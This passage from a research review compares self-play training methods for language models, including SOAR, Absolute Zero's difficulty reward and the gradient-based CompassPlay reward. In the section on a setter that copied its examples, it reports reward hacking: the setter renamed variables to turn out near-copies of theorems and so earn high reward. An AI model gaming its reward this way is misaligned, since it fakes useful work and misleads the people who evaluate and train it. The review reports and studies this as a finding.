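| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 |

SOAR's setter beat the one trained with Absolute Zero's difficulty reward, but its advantage over an untrained setter was less clear. On both collections, solvers that practised on SOAR's questions did about as well as the best of those that practised on an untrained setter's questions. The two groups' results overlapped more on OlympiadBench, a third collection not used in the setter's reward. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the original model can already write useful questions, and that training makes it do so more reliably.

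The difficulty reward seems to have narrowed the setter's questions. By one measure of diversity in meaning, 128 questions from the untrained setter contained the equivalent of about 35 distinct ones. The figure stayed between 32 and 35 for SOAR's setters but fell to 11 under the difficulty reward. One of the three setters trained for difficulty wrote questions from which solvers learned little or nothing about the hard problems.

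Sundaram and colleagues argue that a stuck solver needs coherent and varied questions more than correct answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked the answers to 36.5 per cent of the questions from SOAR's setter as correct, compared with 55.5 per cent under the difficulty reward. The argument may hold only for short practice, because the solvers also trained on real problems with correct answers, which could have limited the harm from wrong ones.

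Training one SOAR setter took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours, for a model with only 3 billion parameters. Giving the solver four times as many attempts at the hard problems raised its MATH score only to 12.4, which did not match SOAR, although this control probably used much less computing than SOAR. A more practical objection, based on the last row of the table, is that anyone who already has 128 suitable easier problems can get similar results without training a setter.

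### Estimating what a task will teach

*CompassPlay* tries to predict a task's training value without the extra training runs. Suppose the solver succeeds in half its attempts at each of two programming tasks, one about divisibility and the other about a long series of letter swaps. A difficulty reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, gives 0.5 for both, although the divisibility task is probably better practice for mathematics.

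The method uses gradients to detect such differences. A model's loss on a solution measures how improbable the model finds that solution. The gradient lists how fast the loss would rise as each of the model's parameters increased, and a training step moves the parameters the opposite way. CompassPlay computes one gradient, g, for a verified solution to the new task and another, g_ref, for solutions to reference problems that represent what the researchers want the solver to learn. A small training step of size η on the new task lowers the loss on the reference problems by about

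η(g · g_ref),

where the dot means multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. The setter's reward is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

R = (g · g_ref) / (|g| × |g_ref|).

It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed.

For a model with two parameters and a reference gradient of (4, 3), three tasks with the same solve rate might compare as follows.

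| Task | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 24 | 0.96 |
| B | (−3, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (0, 10) | 30 | 0.60 |

Practice on A helps with the reference problems, while a small step on B has no effect on them. C has the largest dot product only because its gradient is long. Dividing by the gradients' lengths gives the cosine, which ranks A first, so the setter can't raise its reward just by finding tasks with large gradients. In a test with one run of each version, final scores were 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics with the cosine than with the dot product.

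The main coding experiment used Absolute Zero's tasks, with one Qwen2.5-Coder-7B model in both roles. The reference gradient came from 32 mathematics problems with human-written solutions, which the setter never saw and the solver never trained on. CompassPlay gave its reward only for tasks that the solver completed in some but not all of eight attempts. The table shows average percentage scores late in training on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three runs where available.

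| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Solver only | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Setter rewarded for difficulty | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| Setter rewarded for alignment (CompassPlay) | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

Training the setter for difficulty did not improve scores in mathematics, which was outside the training tasks. Solver-only training scored slightly higher, but it was run only once, and its setter still changed because it shared weights with the solver. CompassPlay scored highest in both subjects, but solver-only training produced more than 70 per cent of the same improvement over the starting model.

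The coding result is more convincing than the mathematics result. CompassPlay's lead over the difficulty reward is about 3.5 standard errors in coding but only 1.5 in mathematics. In mathematics, 1.9 points of its 2.3-point lead over solver-only training come from AMC23, a benchmark of 40 problems. On MATH500, which comes from the same collection as the reference problems, solver-only training scored 66.1, CompassPlay 63.3 and the difficulty reward 60.7.

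CompassPlay also had access to the 32 problems and their solutions, which the other methods lacked, and it used more computing. Its runs averaged 95 GPU-hours, compared with 71 for the difficulty reward. When both had used about 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

CompassPlay built its own version of SOAR because it found no public code. After 109 GPU-hours, this version scored below the starting model in both subjects. CompassPlay ran it once, for 20 rounds instead of up to 200, and changed the original recipe in five ways, so the result is weak evidence of how well SOAR works at full length.

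### A setter that copied its examples

CompassPlay also tested the method on the 3,323 Lean theorems that Bailey and colleagues had used. The setter was given a theorem the solver had already proved and asked to write a new one. The reference gradient came from the solver's proof of the given theorem, so no human-written proofs were needed.

The setter could easily exploit this by renaming a theorem's variables, which leaves its proof, and therefore its gradient, almost unchanged. By round 75, 96 per cent of the eligible new theorems were near-copies of theorems the setter had been shown. A check at round 39 found that 77.5 per cent were identical to the original apart from names and spacing.

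The researchers then multiplied the reward by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens the two theorems share divided by the number of distinct tokens that appear in either. A renamed copy with a cosine of 0.98 and a J of 0.9 earns about 0.1, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and a J of 0.3 earns 0.35. Near-copies stayed below 0.5 per cent from round 60 until the run ended at round 150.

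With this change, CompassPlay needed 93 rounds to prove as many target theorems as training with the difficulty reward did in 150, and it used 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). By round 150 it had proved only slightly more theorems, 2,031 compared with 2,010. Progress is slow late in such a run, so even a small lead can take many rounds to gain. Each method was run only once. The setter was learning in both runs, so the comparison shows the effect of a better reward, not the effect of training the setter.

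### What self-play changes in a model

*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* found that the setter's questions got harder as Absolute Zero trained. The researchers had the trained 7B model and its base model answer 800 questions from different stages of training, eight times each. Later questions had lower solve rates, and the trained model adjusted the length of its answers to the difficulty of the question more than the base model did.

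The researchers also found that about 46 per cent of the 7B model's parameters kept exactly the same value after training. Ordinary reinforcement learning left more of them unchanged, and training on worked examples left fewer. They suggest that the intermediate figure reflects the mixture of writing new tasks and solving them, but they compared models from different projects, so other differences in training could also explain it.

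Their finding that the base model catches up when both models get many attempts comes with a theoretical argument. Reinforcement learning only changes the probabilities of answers a model already produces, so it can't teach a solution the base model has no chance of producing. In practice, a neural network gives almost any text some small probability, so the limit applies to solutions too rare to turn up in training. SOAR is based on the idea that easier practice tasks might make those solutions more common.

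The paper's experiments don't establish its conclusion that the setter is "the critical component for improvement", because it reports entropy but not accuracy for the run with an untrained setter. The solver needs a source of tasks, but Zhao and colleagues' 1.4-point difference suggests that the source doesn't have to learn much.

### Where a trained setter has clearly helped

Training the setter matters most when an untrained one can't produce useful tasks. In the 2017 maze, Bob learned faster when Alice was trained than when she acted at random. A pretrained language model starts out much better, since it can write sensible programs and mathematics questions before any reward-based training.

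A trained setter can also help when a run lasts long enough for the solver to exhaust a frozen setter's tasks. In Bailey and colleagues' Lean experiments, a frozen setter did worse than setters that kept learning and were shown the unproved target theorems, but better than one that kept learning without being shown them. Among shorter runs with language models, the most consistent evidence comes from the dual-play experiments, where training the setter gave a modest gain at every model size. The evidence that a trained setter improves skills outside the training tasks is weaker. CompassPlay beat solver-only training in mathematics, but the comparison included a single solver-only run, and most of the lead came from one small benchmark.

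For robot arms the question is still open, because the OpenAI study did not test whether an untrained Alice could have supplied the demonstrations Bob needed.
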